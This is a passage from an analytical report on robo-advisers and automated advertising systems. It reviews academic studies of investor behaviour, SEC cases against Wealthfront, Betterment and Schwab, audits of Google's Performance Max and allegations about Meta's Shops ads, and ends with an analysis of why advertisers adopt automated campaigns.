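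*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies a robo-adviser that the asset manager Amundi, where Brière worked, introduced in employee savings plans in France. The robo-adviser proposes a portfolio when a client subscribes and alerts her when her holdings drift too far from the target. She can follow or ignore each. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?*, the data cover 770 firms from 2016 to 2021, with more than 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who looked at the service and declined it.

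Subscribers paid more attention to their savings and traded more. After an alert they moved their portfolios closer to their targets, and their returns rose. Bianchi and Brière also calculated that clients would have earned only slightly more if the software had rebalanced without asking, so keeping the final decision cost them little on average.

### A German bank's clients

Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, followed the 11,145 people who joined a German online bank's robo-adviser between its launch in 2014 and October 2017. About 40 per cent were already clients of the bank, so it had records of their earlier portfolios. The service asks clients how much they will invest, whether once or regularly, for how long, and at what risk. They must then choose index funds, actively managed funds or a mix, with no default, and they can replace any fund on the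 proposed list.

After these clients joined, the share of their portfolios in risky assets rose by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6 per cent. The share in index funds rose by 20.6 points, from 11.6 per cent, and their preference for German investments weakened. The average number of logins rose by 73 per cent. They also bought more often, even excluding the first two months, when joining required a purchase. The study does not estimate the cost of the extra trades.

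Portfolios changed more for clients who had managed their own money than for those who had used a human adviser. The share in index funds rose by 21.2 percentage points for the first group and 4.7 for the second, while the share in risky assets rose by 9.7 points for the first and 5.2 for the second.

The bank advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the service from a client's own change of mind. If people joined because they had already decided to take more risk, those who joined unprompted should have changed the most. Loos and colleagues found instead that clients who joined after an advertisement changed more. They call this limited evidence, because responding to an advertisement is also a choice.

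A stronger test is possible because the bank advertised to more than 106,000 clients and left out about 7,000 at random. Dividing the difference between the two groups' portfolios by the difference in their joining rates estimates the effect of joining on those who joined because of the advertising. The 2024 draft describes this calculation as a plan, and the result may be imprecise. If 4 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second joined, and joining raised the risky share by 9.5 percentage points, the groups' average risky shares would differ by only 0.19 points. With about 7,000 people in the smaller group, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

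### Services that trade for the client

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) is the largest study of full delegation. It covers 55,202 Vanguard clients who had managed their own accounts, joined the company's Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Their median age was 65 and their median portfolio was about $408,000. A human adviser explains the plan before the client accepts it, and an algorithm then checks the portfolio every quarter and trades when it has drifted too far. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there so that he could use the data.

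| Average share of the portfolio | Month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |

Clients' portfolios also became more alike. The middle 80 per cent of clients held between about 25 and 100 per cent of their portfolios in shares before joining, and between 40 and 85 per cent afterwards.

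Rossi and Utkus estimate that volatility fell by 15.8 per cent while expected return fell only slightly, so the Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1 per cent. For example, a portfolio with an expected return 4 points above that of a safe asset and a volatility of 10 points has a ratio of 0.40. If that margin falls to 3.91 points and volatility to 8.42, the ratio rises to 0.464. The expected returns are estimates based on how strongly each holding tends to move with the world share market, not the returns clients actually earned. By this measure, clients who had held few shares, often with much of their money in cash, gained the most.

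The fall in fees that Rossi and Utkus report is in the funds' own charges, which dropped from 0.23 to 0.10 per cent a year. Vanguard also charges up to 0.30 per cent for the service, so the yearly total on $400,000 can rise from $920 to $1,600. Subtracting the extra 0.17 points from the return in the example lowers the new ratio to about 0.44, which is still better than 0.40.

The clients also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450. They use an estimated wage of $72 an hour and assume that the clients still work, which is generous for people with a median age of 65.

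In the month the service started, clients logged in on five more days than before, perhaps to see what it was doing. Almost three years later, they logged in on about 1.5 fewer days a month, against an average of 4.3 for people without the service. They still used the mobile app more than before, mostly to glance at their balance.

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied Wealthfront, which relies purely on software. In July 2015 it unexpectedly cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. For a household with $6,000 in savings, the minimum fell from 83 per cent of savings to 8 per cent. The share of new clients from the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution more than doubled, rising by 16 percentage points. Before the cut, most new clients from this group had deposited exactly $5,000, a sign that the minimum was holding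 them back. Participation by the poorest fifth did not change.

Reher and Sokolinski then used a model of saving over a lifetime to estimate what access was worth to the new clients. They put it at 0.8 per cent of lifetime consumption, and at 1.7 per cent for people over 55, who have less time to build up the old minimum from their wages. They assumed that the expected return on Wealthfront's portfolios was 2 percentage points a year higher than on portfolios people build themselves, partly because Wealthfront's hold more bonds. Without the extra bonds, the benefit would be 70 per cent smaller. The estimate therefore depends on bond returns being as good as they were in the past, and bonds lost heavily in 2022.

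### Approval against full delegation

| Service | What the client approves | Risk | Client's trading | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian brokerage | Each batch of trades | Volatility down, mainly for those with few shares | Fees up about 15% | One more login day a month |
| French savings plans | The first proposal and each later change | Holdings closer to target | Up | Up |
| German bank | The type of fund and the list of funds | Risky share up 9.5 points; less concentrated | Purchases up | Logins up 73% |
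| Vanguard | The plan, once | Volatility down 15.8% | Own transactions down from 5.2 to 2.7 a month | Up at first, then down |

The clients who had to approve changes became more active, while the Vanguard clients eventually became less active. This fits how much each service requires clients to do, but the services also differ in country, investments, and the age and wealth of their clients. The fall in trading at Vanguard is smaller than it looks, because many clients had been rearranging their accounts in the month before they joined.

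Researchers disagree about how much clients lose when a robo-adviser needs their approval to make changes. Rossi and Utkus argue that advice works only if the service carries it out automatically. They cite an earlier experiment in which German households received unbiased advice and very few followed it. Bianchi and Brière found that French clients could keep control and lose little by it. Both may be right, because the two groups differed. The French service sends an alert when a change is due, and its subscribers had chosen to receive alerts, while most of the German households had never asked for advice.

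Whether the client must approve trades probably matters most when markets fall. Suppose a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares lose 30 per cent while bonds stay flat. Returning to a 60/40 split means buying $720 of shares. An automatic service does this, but a frightened client may refuse. If shares then recover fully, refusing has cost her $309. If they fall by another 30 per cent, she is $216 better off for having refused. The average cost of refusing over several years can therefore be small even if the decision is important in a particular month.

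### Overrides, departures and falling markets

There is little evidence on how often clients overrule a service that trades for them. Vanguard's clients can ask a human adviser to change their holdings. Rossi and Utkus could not observe these requests in their data but understood them to be rare.

Fewer than 5 per cent of clients left Vanguard's service in a typical year. After four years, it had kept almost 90 per cent of clients with between $1 million and $5 million, 83 per cent of those with between $500,000 and $1 million, and 76 per cent of those with less. The smallest accounts had no dedicated adviser, and Rossi and Utkus see the difference as a sign that human contact keeps clients from leaving. But Vanguard assigns advisers by account size, so clients with and without one differ in other ways too. Clients who had arranged their own appointments with an adviser were also less likely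 to leave, though they may already have been more committed.

People were more likely to join Vanguard's robo-advice service when markets were volatile, and those who joined at such times were somewhat less likely to leave. Clients who had held more in shares before joining were more likely to leave.

None of these studies shows what clients do in a long slump. The Indian and German records end in 2017, and Vanguard's clients joined while markets were mostly rising. The French data include the crash of March 2020, but shares recovered within months, and a six-year average cannot show how clients responded to alerts that month. A better test would follow clients through 2022, when shares and bonds fell together, so cautious portfolios gave less protection than usual.

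### Who joined, and what they would have earned

Account records show what people did but seldom why. Vanguard's data include more than 300,000 people who had shown an interest in the service, of whom 31 per cent joined. Rossi and Utkus found that high fund charges, volatile portfolios, little investment abroad and a meeting arranged by a Vanguard adviser all made joining more likely. Together, though, the traits they measured explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in who joined. The rest could be due to anything they didn't measure, such as a retirement or a friend's recommendation.

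The records also cover only accounts at Vanguard, where Rossi and Utkus estimate that the median client kept about 55 per cent of her financial wealth. A client who sold shares there and bought the same shares through another broker would wrongly appear to have become more cautious. Rossi and Utkus repeated the analysis on clients who seemed to hold everything at Vanguard and got almost the same results, which makes this a smaller worry.

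It is hard to know what clients would have earned without the service. In rising markets, almost any client who moved from cash into shares did well, and many would have moved some of that money eventually. In *Automated Financial Management*, Reher and Sun took ordinary brokerage accounts whose details had passed through an online advice tool and compared each with the automated portfolio it would have received. This avoids comparing different people, but it assumes investors would have left the automated portfolio alone. It also covers only people curious enough to use the tool.

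Even a sound estimate for people who joined may not apply to others. In *Discussion of “Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management”*, Reuter (2022) raised this concern about an earlier version of the Wealthfront study. Reher and Sokolinski acknowledge that their investors were probably more sophisticated than the average American. They argue that less sophisticated people would gain more from the same portfolio but would be less likely to sign up for it.

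### The market for robo-advisers

According to Reher and Sokolinski, the five largest American robo-advisers managed $283 billion in 2020, up from $30.4 billion in 2015. In early 2019 Vanguard's service held $115 billion, more than Schwab, Betterment, Wealthfront and Personal Capital combined. Such totals depend on whether one counts hybrid services like Vanguard's, which combine software with human advisers.

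Firms earn little from small accounts. D'Acunto and his co-authors give customer numbers for late 2017 that imply an average account of about $39,000 at Betterment and $53,000 at Wealthfront. At a fee of 0.25 per cent a year, typical of these services, the average account brings in about $98 a year at Betterment and $132 at Wealthfront. A firm with accounts this small needs a great many clients or another source of income. Vanguard's 0.30 per cent fee brings in $1,200 a year on a $400,000 account, which leaves room to pay for a human adviser.

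JPMorgan closed its automated investing service in 2024. The same year, Goldman Sachs, which was retreating from consumer banking, transferred its robo-adviser's accounts to Betterment. When a service closes, its clients must accept a new provider, move their money or manage it themselves.

Wealthfront did the opposite. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront sparks robo price war, drops account minimum to $500* (2015) reported that Wealthfront's chief executive, Adam Nash, used the lower minimum to attack rivals that charged monthly fees on small accounts. This competition put pressure on providers and gave savers a cheaper offer. Wealthfront is now a listed company. Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets* reports that assets on its platform rose by 12 per cent to $99 billion in the quarter it announced in September 2026, while revenue rose by only 1 per cent to $91.9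 million. Each dollar on the platform therefore brought in about a tenth less revenue than a year earlier. Much of the $99 billion is cash in interest-bearing accounts, so the portfolio software manages less than that.

### AI agents at brokerages

The newest services let investors ask for help in ordinary language. *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Robinhood and Schwab were introducing AI agents and assistants in autumn 2026. It also describes a Vanguard survey in which investors trusted human advisers slightly more than chatbots. Vanguard, which has a commercial interest because it sells access to human advisers, concluded that AI advice was making them more valuable.

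How much the client decides depends on the permission she gives. If an assistant only answers questions or suggests trades, she chooses each trade herself, as the Indian clients did. If she lets an agent place orders, she sets the goal and the limits, and the agent decides the timing and often the investments. She gives up more control than a Wealthfront client, who can see in advance which funds a given risk score leads to and gets the same portfolio as any other client with the same profile.

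The Indian study is probably the closest guide to the effects of an assistant that suggests individual shares. Such an assistant makes trading easier, so people with one or two shares may spread their risk better, while those who were already diversified may just trade more. Robinhood earns much of its revenue from customers' trades, so it would gain from both groups. Vanguard's clients pay a percentage of their assets, and the firm earns nothing extra when its software buys or sells for them.

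## Investigations, audits and enforcement cases

Researchers depend on firms to share account records voluntarily, but regulators can demand them, and outside auditors and former employees sometimes reveal what a platform had not disclosed. These cases show how an automated system can fail users who have no way of noticing, but not how common such failures are, because investigators choose cases that already look suspicious and hidden faults go uncounted.

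### Tax-loss selling that did not work as described

The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first enforcement cases against robo-advisers in December 2018 (SEC, 2018). One concerned tax-loss selling at Wealthfront, which then managed over $11 billion. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales, in which an investor sells a fund at a loss, buys a nearly identical one within 30 days and so cannot claim the loss for tax. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (2018), it did not, and wash sales occurred in at least 31 per cent of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss selling over three years. Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000.

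The 31 per cent is the share of accounts affected, and does not measure how much of the tax benefit clients lost. If the software sells a fund for $4,000 at a loss of $1,000, and two weeks later puts a $400 deposit into the same fund at the same price, the client has bought back a tenth of what she sold and cannot yet claim $100 of the loss. Her account would count the same as one that lost the whole benefit.

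The law firm Seward & Kissel (2023) explains that Betterment told clients it scanned their accounts every day for investments to sell at a loss, but later switched to scanning every other day. If a fund bought for $5,000 closes at $4,600 on Tuesday and is back at $5,000 on Wednesday, software that scans only on Monday and Wednesday misses the $400 loss. Bloomberg Tax's *Betterment to Pay SEC $9 Million to Settle Tax Harvesting Case* (2023) adds that Betterment did not disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients, and that two coding errors kept the software from taking any losses for some clients.

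Problems with Betterment's tax-loss harvesting affected more than 25,000 accounts between 2016 and 2019 and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023). Few clients would have noticed, because the loss averaged about $160 an account and their accounts showed only the losses the software had taken, not the ones it had missed. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2023) also charged the company with failing to tell clients about changes to their contracts and failing to keep required records.

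In the other case from 2018, the robo-adviser Hedgeable published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two rivals. FindKnowDo's *Robo-Advisers Settle SEC Charges for False Statements and Misleading Advertising* reports that Hedgeable included only a small subset of its own clients, did not use the rivals' actual trading models, and made mistakes in applying its own method. Hedgeable paid $80,000 to settle the charges.

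### Schwab's free robo-adviser

The brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The software kept part of every account in cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Schwab stated in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to ThinkAdvisor (2022), the SEC found that Schwab had set the amount so that its bank would earn at least a certain sum.

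Suppose a client has $50,000 with such a service, which keeps 10 per cent ($5,000) in cash earning 0.5 per cent. A typical rival keeps no cash and charges a visible fee of 0.25 per cent a year, or $125.

| Return on the rest of the portfolio | Interest on the $5,000 in cash | What the $5,000 would have earned if invested | Cost of the cash to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $25 | $350 | $325 |
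| 3% | $25 | $150 | $125 |
| −10% | $25 | −$500 | She is $525 better off |

If investments return 7 per cent, the free service costs the client more than two and a half times as much as the one that charges a fee. At that return, any cash share above about 3.8 per cent costs her more than the $125 fee. She can't detect this cost from her results, because her statement shows only the cash and the $25 of interest, and in a bad year the cash helps her. The firm can still earn as much as its rival. If the bank lends the $5,000 at 3 per cent, it makes $125 after paying the client her interest.

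This example makes the cash look somewhat worse than it is, because a client who holds less cash and more shares also takes more risk. A fair comparison needs a portfolio with less cash and the same risk. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less at the same level of risk.

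Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, of which about $52 million was repaid gains with interest and $135 million was a penalty. The law firm Seward & Kissel puts the bank's earnings from the interest spread at almost $46 million by 2018, so the repayment roughly matched what the bank had made. SEC examiners, who inspect investment advisers' records, contributed to the investigation. A federal judge had dismissed a class action by Schwab's clients six days before the settlement.

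In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022), Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings and said the SEC's order acknowledged that the company had addressed these matters years earlier. In the attached disclosures, Schwab warns clients that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", whereas the SEC had said it did so under most conditions.

Competition seems to have influenced the design. Shidler (2022), in *Charles Schwab & Co. will pay $187 million settlement*, writes that Schwab adopted the practice to catch up with Betterment and Wealthfront and keep pace with Vanguard. Savers can easily compare advisory fees, so a firm that wants to undercut its rivals gains by moving its charge to where clients do not look. In this case, competition lowered the visible fee but probably raised the total cost for many clients.

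### Where Google's automated ads ran

Adalytics, a research firm that works for large advertisers, published three critical audits of Google's advertising in 2023. The first, in June, alleged that Google had sold advertisers video ads that were meant to play with sound inside other videos, but that some websites showed them muted and out of sight. Google said that several independent measurement firms had debunked the audit.

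The second, Adalytics' *Are YouTube Advertisers Inadvertently Harvesting Data From Millions of Children?*, came out in August. It alleged that Performance Max appeared to place ads for products aimed at adults on YouTube channels marked "made for kids". Advertisers told Adalytics that they could not check, because Performance Max did not give them enough detail about where their ads had run. Search Engine Land reported that the agency group IPG advised clients to pause Performance Max.

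Google's vice president for ads rejected the audit in *Our strict privacy standards around made for kids content* (Taylor, 2023). He wrote that Google does not personalise ads on children's content and that advertisers can exclude such content from any campaign, including Performance Max, with one click. He added that a channel marked as made for kids can contain videos that are not. If so, a list of channels is weaker evidence than Adalytics claimed. Advertisers would also need a list of videos to check whether their ads ran on children's content, which supports the complaint about reporting.

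Taylor wrote in his reply that advertisers "are in complete control of where their ads run". The third audit, in November, gave reason to doubt this. A large company had asked Adalytics to find out why its search ads were appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site the company had blocked years before. The ads came through Google's search partners, websites that embed a Google search box and show Google's search ads beside the results. Advertisers could opt out of these sites in ordinary Search campaigns but not in Performance Max, and Google did not tell them which sites had shown their ads.

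Google described its search partner network as "hundreds of non-Google websites". Adalytics searched the web for the code of Google's search box and identified 36,612 likely partner sites, and AdExchanger's *Adalytics Exposes An Alleged $10.5 Billion Black Hole* later put the total at more than 80,000. Adalytics then ran searches on these sites. Its report, *Does a lack of transparency create brand safety concerns for search advertisers?*, includes pictures of FBI ads on the website of an Iranian steel company under American sanctions, and of Tesco and Disney ads on pornographic sites. The links behind some of these ads contained the label "pmax", which is good but not conclusive evidence that Performance Max placed them, because advertisers write such labels themselves.

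In one case, a click anywhere on an Italian pornographic site opened a second tab that automatically searched for a student discount on *The Economist* and displayed the magazine's ad.

Google called the claims "wildly exaggerated". Its spokesperson told Search Engine Land, in *Google advertisers can now opt out of Search Network*, that the placements "rarely occurred before they intentionally triggered them". Taylor said that Google's analysis had not found revenue going to any sanctioned company. Both sides may be right. Adalytics proved that the ads could appear, and AdExchanger's reporters produced similar placements themselves, but test searches don't show how often real visitors trigger such ads. Google's logs could show this, but advertisers had no access to them. Adalytics also conceded that advertisers may have paid nothing for these placements, because Google charges for search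 ads only when someone clicks.

Adalytics had better evidence on how much advertisers spent outside Google's own search pages, from data on over $1 billion of search campaigns run by its clients and other advertisers. Search partners, together with an option that extends search ads to the Display Network, accounted for 47.7 per cent of the ad views but only 6.7 per cent of the spending. Advertisers therefore spent about a thirteenth as much per view there as on Google's search pages. If clicks cost about the same in both places, as Adalytics's founder Krzysztof Franaszek told AdExchanger, people clicked on these ads about a thirteenth as often.

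The widely reported estimate that search partners bring in $10.5 billion a year is much weaker. It applies a similar share of spending to all of Google's search revenue, although Adalytics warned that its sample was very likely unrepresentative. AdExchanger doubted that people make that many genuine searches on such sites and suggested that fraud might account for part of the money.

The audits still changed the product. Google let advertisers opt out of its search partner sites in every type of campaign, though for Performance Max only until 1 March 2024. Three days later, it began offering Performance Max advertisers a report on the individual partner sites and extended account-level site exclusions to those sites, according to Search Engine Land. The report counts only ad views. Ebiquity, a firm that audits media spending, objected in *Tackling Google's Enhanced Transparency and Control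 updates* that it left out clicks, costs and conversion value. In February 2026 the advertising specialist Thomas Eccel said his report had been empty until that week, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Now Shows PMax Placement Report Details* (2026).

Franaszek said two very large companies had stopped using Performance Max until Google offered an opt-out or a way to block individual sites. A small shop with no specialist could not have stopped as easily.

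### Meta's count of Shops ads sales

In February 2025, Meta dismissed Samujjal Purkayastha, a product manager on its Shops ads, a format for online retailers. He then brought a claim before an employment tribunal in London. According to PPC Land, he alleges that Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that the reported return on ad spend for Shops ads was 17 to 19 per cent too high. He says Meta had counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue without telling advertisers.

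Suppose a shop spends $100 on ads and sells goods worth $400, and customers pay another $72 for shipping and tax. The dashboard would show a ROAS of 4.72 instead of 4.0, which is 18 per cent too high. A campaign shown at 4.0 would really return about 3.4. A shop that keeps 28 cents of each dollar of goods sold breaks even at about 3.6, so it would lose money on that campaign while appearing to make a profit. Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* reports that Meta's other ad products did not normally count revenue in this way. If that is right, Shops ads would also have looked better than they should have compared with those products.

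Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidised the bids for Shops ads and, according to TipRanks, he claims that Mark Zuckerberg approved $160 million of free placements during testing. A subsidy misleads even an advertiser who counts her revenue correctly. If $100 buys $125 worth of ad slots during a test, her return is about a quarter higher than it will be when the subsidy ends.

Meta said the allegations were without merit and that it was defending the case, according to Storyboard18's *Whistleblower claims Meta inflated Shops Ads performance* (2025). It told reporters that it had full confidence in its performance reviews, which suggests it will argue that it dismissed Purkayastha for poor work. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025) records that on 20 August 2025 a judge refused him interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed employee's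 contract in force until the full hearing. The ruling did not decide whether Meta's figures were wrong. TipRanks reported that the judge thought the claim could have merit and that a full hearing would follow.

The allegations come from one side of an employment dispute and rely on an internal review that is not public. Advertisers could test part of the claim by comparing the order values Meta reported with their own records, but an 18 per cent gap might not look suspicious to them. They already expect some difference because Meta credits sales by its own rules and estimates some of them.

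### Turkey's inquiry into Performance Max

In June 2025 Turkey's competition board opened an investigation that concerns the design of Google's Performance Max. The Turkish Competition Authority's *A decision to open an investigation* (2025) lists three concerns. Google may have used its power in search advertising to gain business for its other ad services, because one campaign covers them all. It may have distorted competition by combining data from sources such as the Chrome browser and Android phones. It may also have exploited advertisers through a "lack of transparency and control" in the product.

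The first concern bears most directly on why advertisers adopted these systems. Suppose a shop wants only search ads, but the product it chooses also spends 20 per cent of its budget on other channels. Those channels gain revenue without having to win the shop's business separately. If many advertisers are in that position, spending on the other channels is poor evidence that advertisers prefer those channels. But the board reached its concerns in a preliminary inquiry, and its decision does not establish that Google broke the law.

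An earlier Turkish case included an allegation that Google prevented independent firms from verifying and measuring YouTube ads. The Turkish Competition Authority (2024) accepted commitments from Google that guarantee certain outside buying platforms access to YouTube's ad space. Turkey's competition board fined Google $74.4 million at the end of the wider investigation, which also covered display advertising and advertising technology (Duvar English, *Turkey's competition board fines Google $74.4M*).

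Adalytics's November audit led Paul Tang, a member of the European Parliament, to urge the European Commission to use its audit powers on Performance Max and other bidding algorithms. Adalytics had captured images of the Commission's own ads on Russian and Iranian websites.

### Who could find the fault

| Fault | What the user could see | Where the proof was |
|---|---|---|
| Wash sales at Wealthfront | Her own trades and their dates | Trades in all the enrolled accounts |
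| Missed losses at Betterment | Only the losses the software took | The software and its scanning record |
| Schwab's cash | The amount of cash and its interest | Schwab's internal analyses |
| Ads on unsuitable partner sites | The share of the campaign that ran outside Google | Google's logs; Adalytics found examples from outside |
| Shops ads returns (alleged) | The ROAS that Meta reported | Meta's internal reviews |

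A Wealthfront client could in principle have found a wash sale by checking her own trades, but users in the other cases lacked the records they needed. American investment advisers must keep certain records that SEC examiners can inspect, so the SEC could count the affected accounts at Wealthfront and Betterment. Advertisers have no regulator with similar routine access to Google's or Meta's bidding records. One marketing executive told Adalytics that Google's limited reports "effectively make it impossible to catch these kinds of issues on our own".

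Schwab's misleading disclosures began in 2015 and Betterment's in 2016. The SEC had access to records, but it settled with each firm only about seven years later. Adalytics published its November audit two years after Performance Max launched, but it could show only examples of bad placements and couldn't tell what share of all placements were bad.

Robo-advisers may have more proven cases against them than ad platforms do because they are easier to investigate, not because they treat customers worse. The SEC's cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the findings, although these rest largely on the firms' own records. In *United States v. Google*, by contrast, the court found after a trial that Google had given search advertisers less information and control.

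Advertisers can detect some faults without the platform's records. A geographic holdout that counts the shop's own sales would reveal an overstated return, whether caused by shipping fees, a subsidy or sales that would have happened anyway. Advertisers could not use it to find an ad on a sanctioned company's website, because the ad may not affect sales.

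## Adoption figures and whether competition explains them

Few advertisers could check for the faults Adalytics found, yet most large retailers use Performance Max. They may like it, or they may feel unable to stop while their competitors use it.

Writers on AI risk make a general version of the second argument. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armies works like natural selection, favoring those that hand more decisions to AI while the others copy them or fail. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and government. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, and write that people who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They also expect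 firms to stop training people for tasks that software may soon do, which would make the change hard to reverse. The shortage of junior jobs at ad agencies may be an early case of this.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about future AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, so advertising can test only a small part of it. But advertising is a good place to test that part, because many shops run more and less automated campaigns side by side.

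### How a rival's software can force a shop to follow

Suppose two shops bid for 1,000 clicks from people searching for garden chairs. Half the clicks come from likely buyers, 6 per cent of whom will buy, and half from browsers, 2 per cent of whom will. A sale is worth $20 to the first shop and $17.50 to the second, before advertising costs. A third bidder offers 50 cents for any click, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

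If neither shop can tell the two kinds of searcher apart, each makes one bid for everyone, based on the average buying rate of 4 per cent. The first shop bids 80 cents and its rival bids 70 cents. The first shop wins every click, pays $700 in total, gets $800 of value and makes $100.

Software that can tell likely buyers from browsers bids separately for each. The table gives the first shop's profit.

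| | Rival makes one bid | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Shop makes one bid | $100 | $25 at best |
| Shop uses the software | $250 | $75 |

The rival's software bids $1.05 for likely buyers and 35 cents for browsers. The first shop's 80-cent bid now wins only browsers, who cost 50 cents and are worth 40. The shop can win back the likely buyers by bidding more than $1.05 for everyone, but then it also pays for the browsers and makes only $25. If it uses the software too, it buys only the likely buyers and makes $75. The software is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, but when both shops use it, the first shop makes $25 less than when neither did.

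Competition pressures shops to use the software only if it identifies buyers better than they can, because otherwise they lose nothing by refusing it. In Haus's tests of Advantage+, manual campaigns did better for 58 per cent of brands, so those brands were under no such pressure to let the software choose their audience.

The pressure on bidding seems to have been stronger. Smarter Ecommerce's *State of Performance Max 2025* (2025) estimates that Google's automated bidding had more than 80 per cent of the market in 2022 and probably more than 90 per cent by 2025. Mike Ryan, who wrote it, asks whether people who still bid by hand are really in control when everyone else in the auction uses the software. In the example, the shop that makes one bid fully controls that bid, but its rival's software determines which customers it can afford.

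### Four explanations and what each predicts

Rivalry among advertisers is one of four plausible reasons for the spread of automated campaigns, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who automates, and when | What happens if manual options improve |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry among advertisers | Shops whose competitors already have, and soonest where many bid for the same customers | Little, because a shop that goes back loses sales |
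| Compulsion by platforms | Many advertisers at once, on dates the platform chooses | Automated campaigns lose share |
| Lost data | Sellers with mostly iPhone customers, after April 2021, and on Meta more than on Google | Little, unless the data come back |
| Convenience or better results | Firms without specialists, anyone who sees better returns, and people who have no rivals | Money moves to whichever campaign earns more for the effort |

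All four explanations can be true, for different advertisers or in different years. Adoption figures also do little to distinguish them, because they show what advertisers did but seldom why.

### How much money goes into automated campaigns

The consultancy Madison and Wall forecast that American advertisers would spend $57 billion on AI-powered ads in 2026, about 12 per cent of the market, according to Visionary Marketing (2026). That would be 63 per cent more than in 2025, while the rest of the market would grow by about 5 per cent.

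Tinuiti, an agency, manages over $4 billion of digital advertising a year. Its *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q1 2025* (2025) found that 93 per cent of its retail clients with Google shopping ads used Performance Max by the end of March 2025. The *Q1 2025 Quarterly Trends Report* (2025) from Skai, an advertising software company, found it in 57 per cent of accounts, up 11 points in a year. Tinuiti's figure is probably higher because it covers only retailers that run shopping ads.

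Share of spending is a better guide to adoption than the number of users, because a retailer that spends only a dollar a day on Performance Max counts as a user. Tinuiti calculates this share for retailers that run both Performance Max and standard Shopping campaigns. The table draws on its reports for Q1, Q3 and Q4 2025 and on Karooya's summary of Tinuiti's Q2 2026 report.

| Quarter | Performance Max's share of Google shopping spending | Change in points |
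|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 69% | |
| Q1 2025 | 53% | −16 |
| Q2 2025 | 59% | +6 |
| Q3 2025 | 68% | +9 |
| Q4 2025 | 62% | −6 |
| Q1 2026 | 67% | +5 |
| Q2 2026 | 60% | −7 |

Performance Max's share fell and rose repeatedly, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was one percentage point higher than a year before. If each shop had to automate because its rivals had, the share should have climbed and stayed up. Retailers evidently can move money out of Performance Max, and many did.

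However, retailers that give up standard Shopping altogether drop out of this sample, so the table would leave out those that delegate the most. Most users of standard Shopping presumably let Google's software set their bids, so the retailers in the table differ mainly in whether they also let the software choose among channels.

The returns also don't suggest that retailers needed Performance Max to keep up with competitors. Its return on ad spend was 7 per cent below that of standard Shopping in the first quarter of 2025, 2 per cent below in the third and 1 per cent below in the fourth. By mid-2026 the two were about level. Tinuiti notes that advertisers have tended to accept a slightly lower return from Performance Max. They may have done so to gain extra sales or to save work. These figures are average returns on attributed sales, so they don't show what the last dollar spent on either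 campaign earned.

The share does not follow the returns closely. It fell by 6 points in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the gap in returns had almost closed. The Christmas season does not explain its changes well either. Tinuiti says that retailers relied more on Performance Max during the 2024 holidays, but the share fell as the 2025 holidays arrived.

Amazon's departure from Google's American shopping auctions on 23 July 2025 was close to a test of whether competition drives automation. Its ads had been appearing in nearly 60 per cent of the auctions that the median retailer entered. If competition pushes advertisers to automate, that pressure should have eased when Amazon left. But Performance Max's share rose from 59 to 68 per cent that quarter before falling back to 62. This is only weak evidence against the competition explanation, because the retailer Temu returned to the auctions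 the same month and many smaller competitors had never left. Automated campaigns may also have been quicker to pick up the clicks that Amazon no longer bought.

Competition should also raise prices, since each shop puts its gains from the software into higher bids. Digiday's *‘CPC pain is real’* reports, citing four media buyers, that search costs rose by as much as 15 per cent for some clients in the first year of AI Max, Google's automated add-on for Search campaigns. But among Tinuiti's clients, the average price of a Google search click rose by only 1 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

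The average price of a click can hide a rise in the price of reaching likely buyers. In the garden-chair example, once both shops use the software, a click from a likely buyer costs $1.05 instead of 70 cents, but a click from someone just browsing falls to 40 cents, so the average rises by less than 4 per cent, to 72.5 cents. To tell whether automation has made customers more expensive, a researcher would need the price of each click and the software's estimate of how likely that person was to buy, and only the platform has both.

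### What compulsion explains

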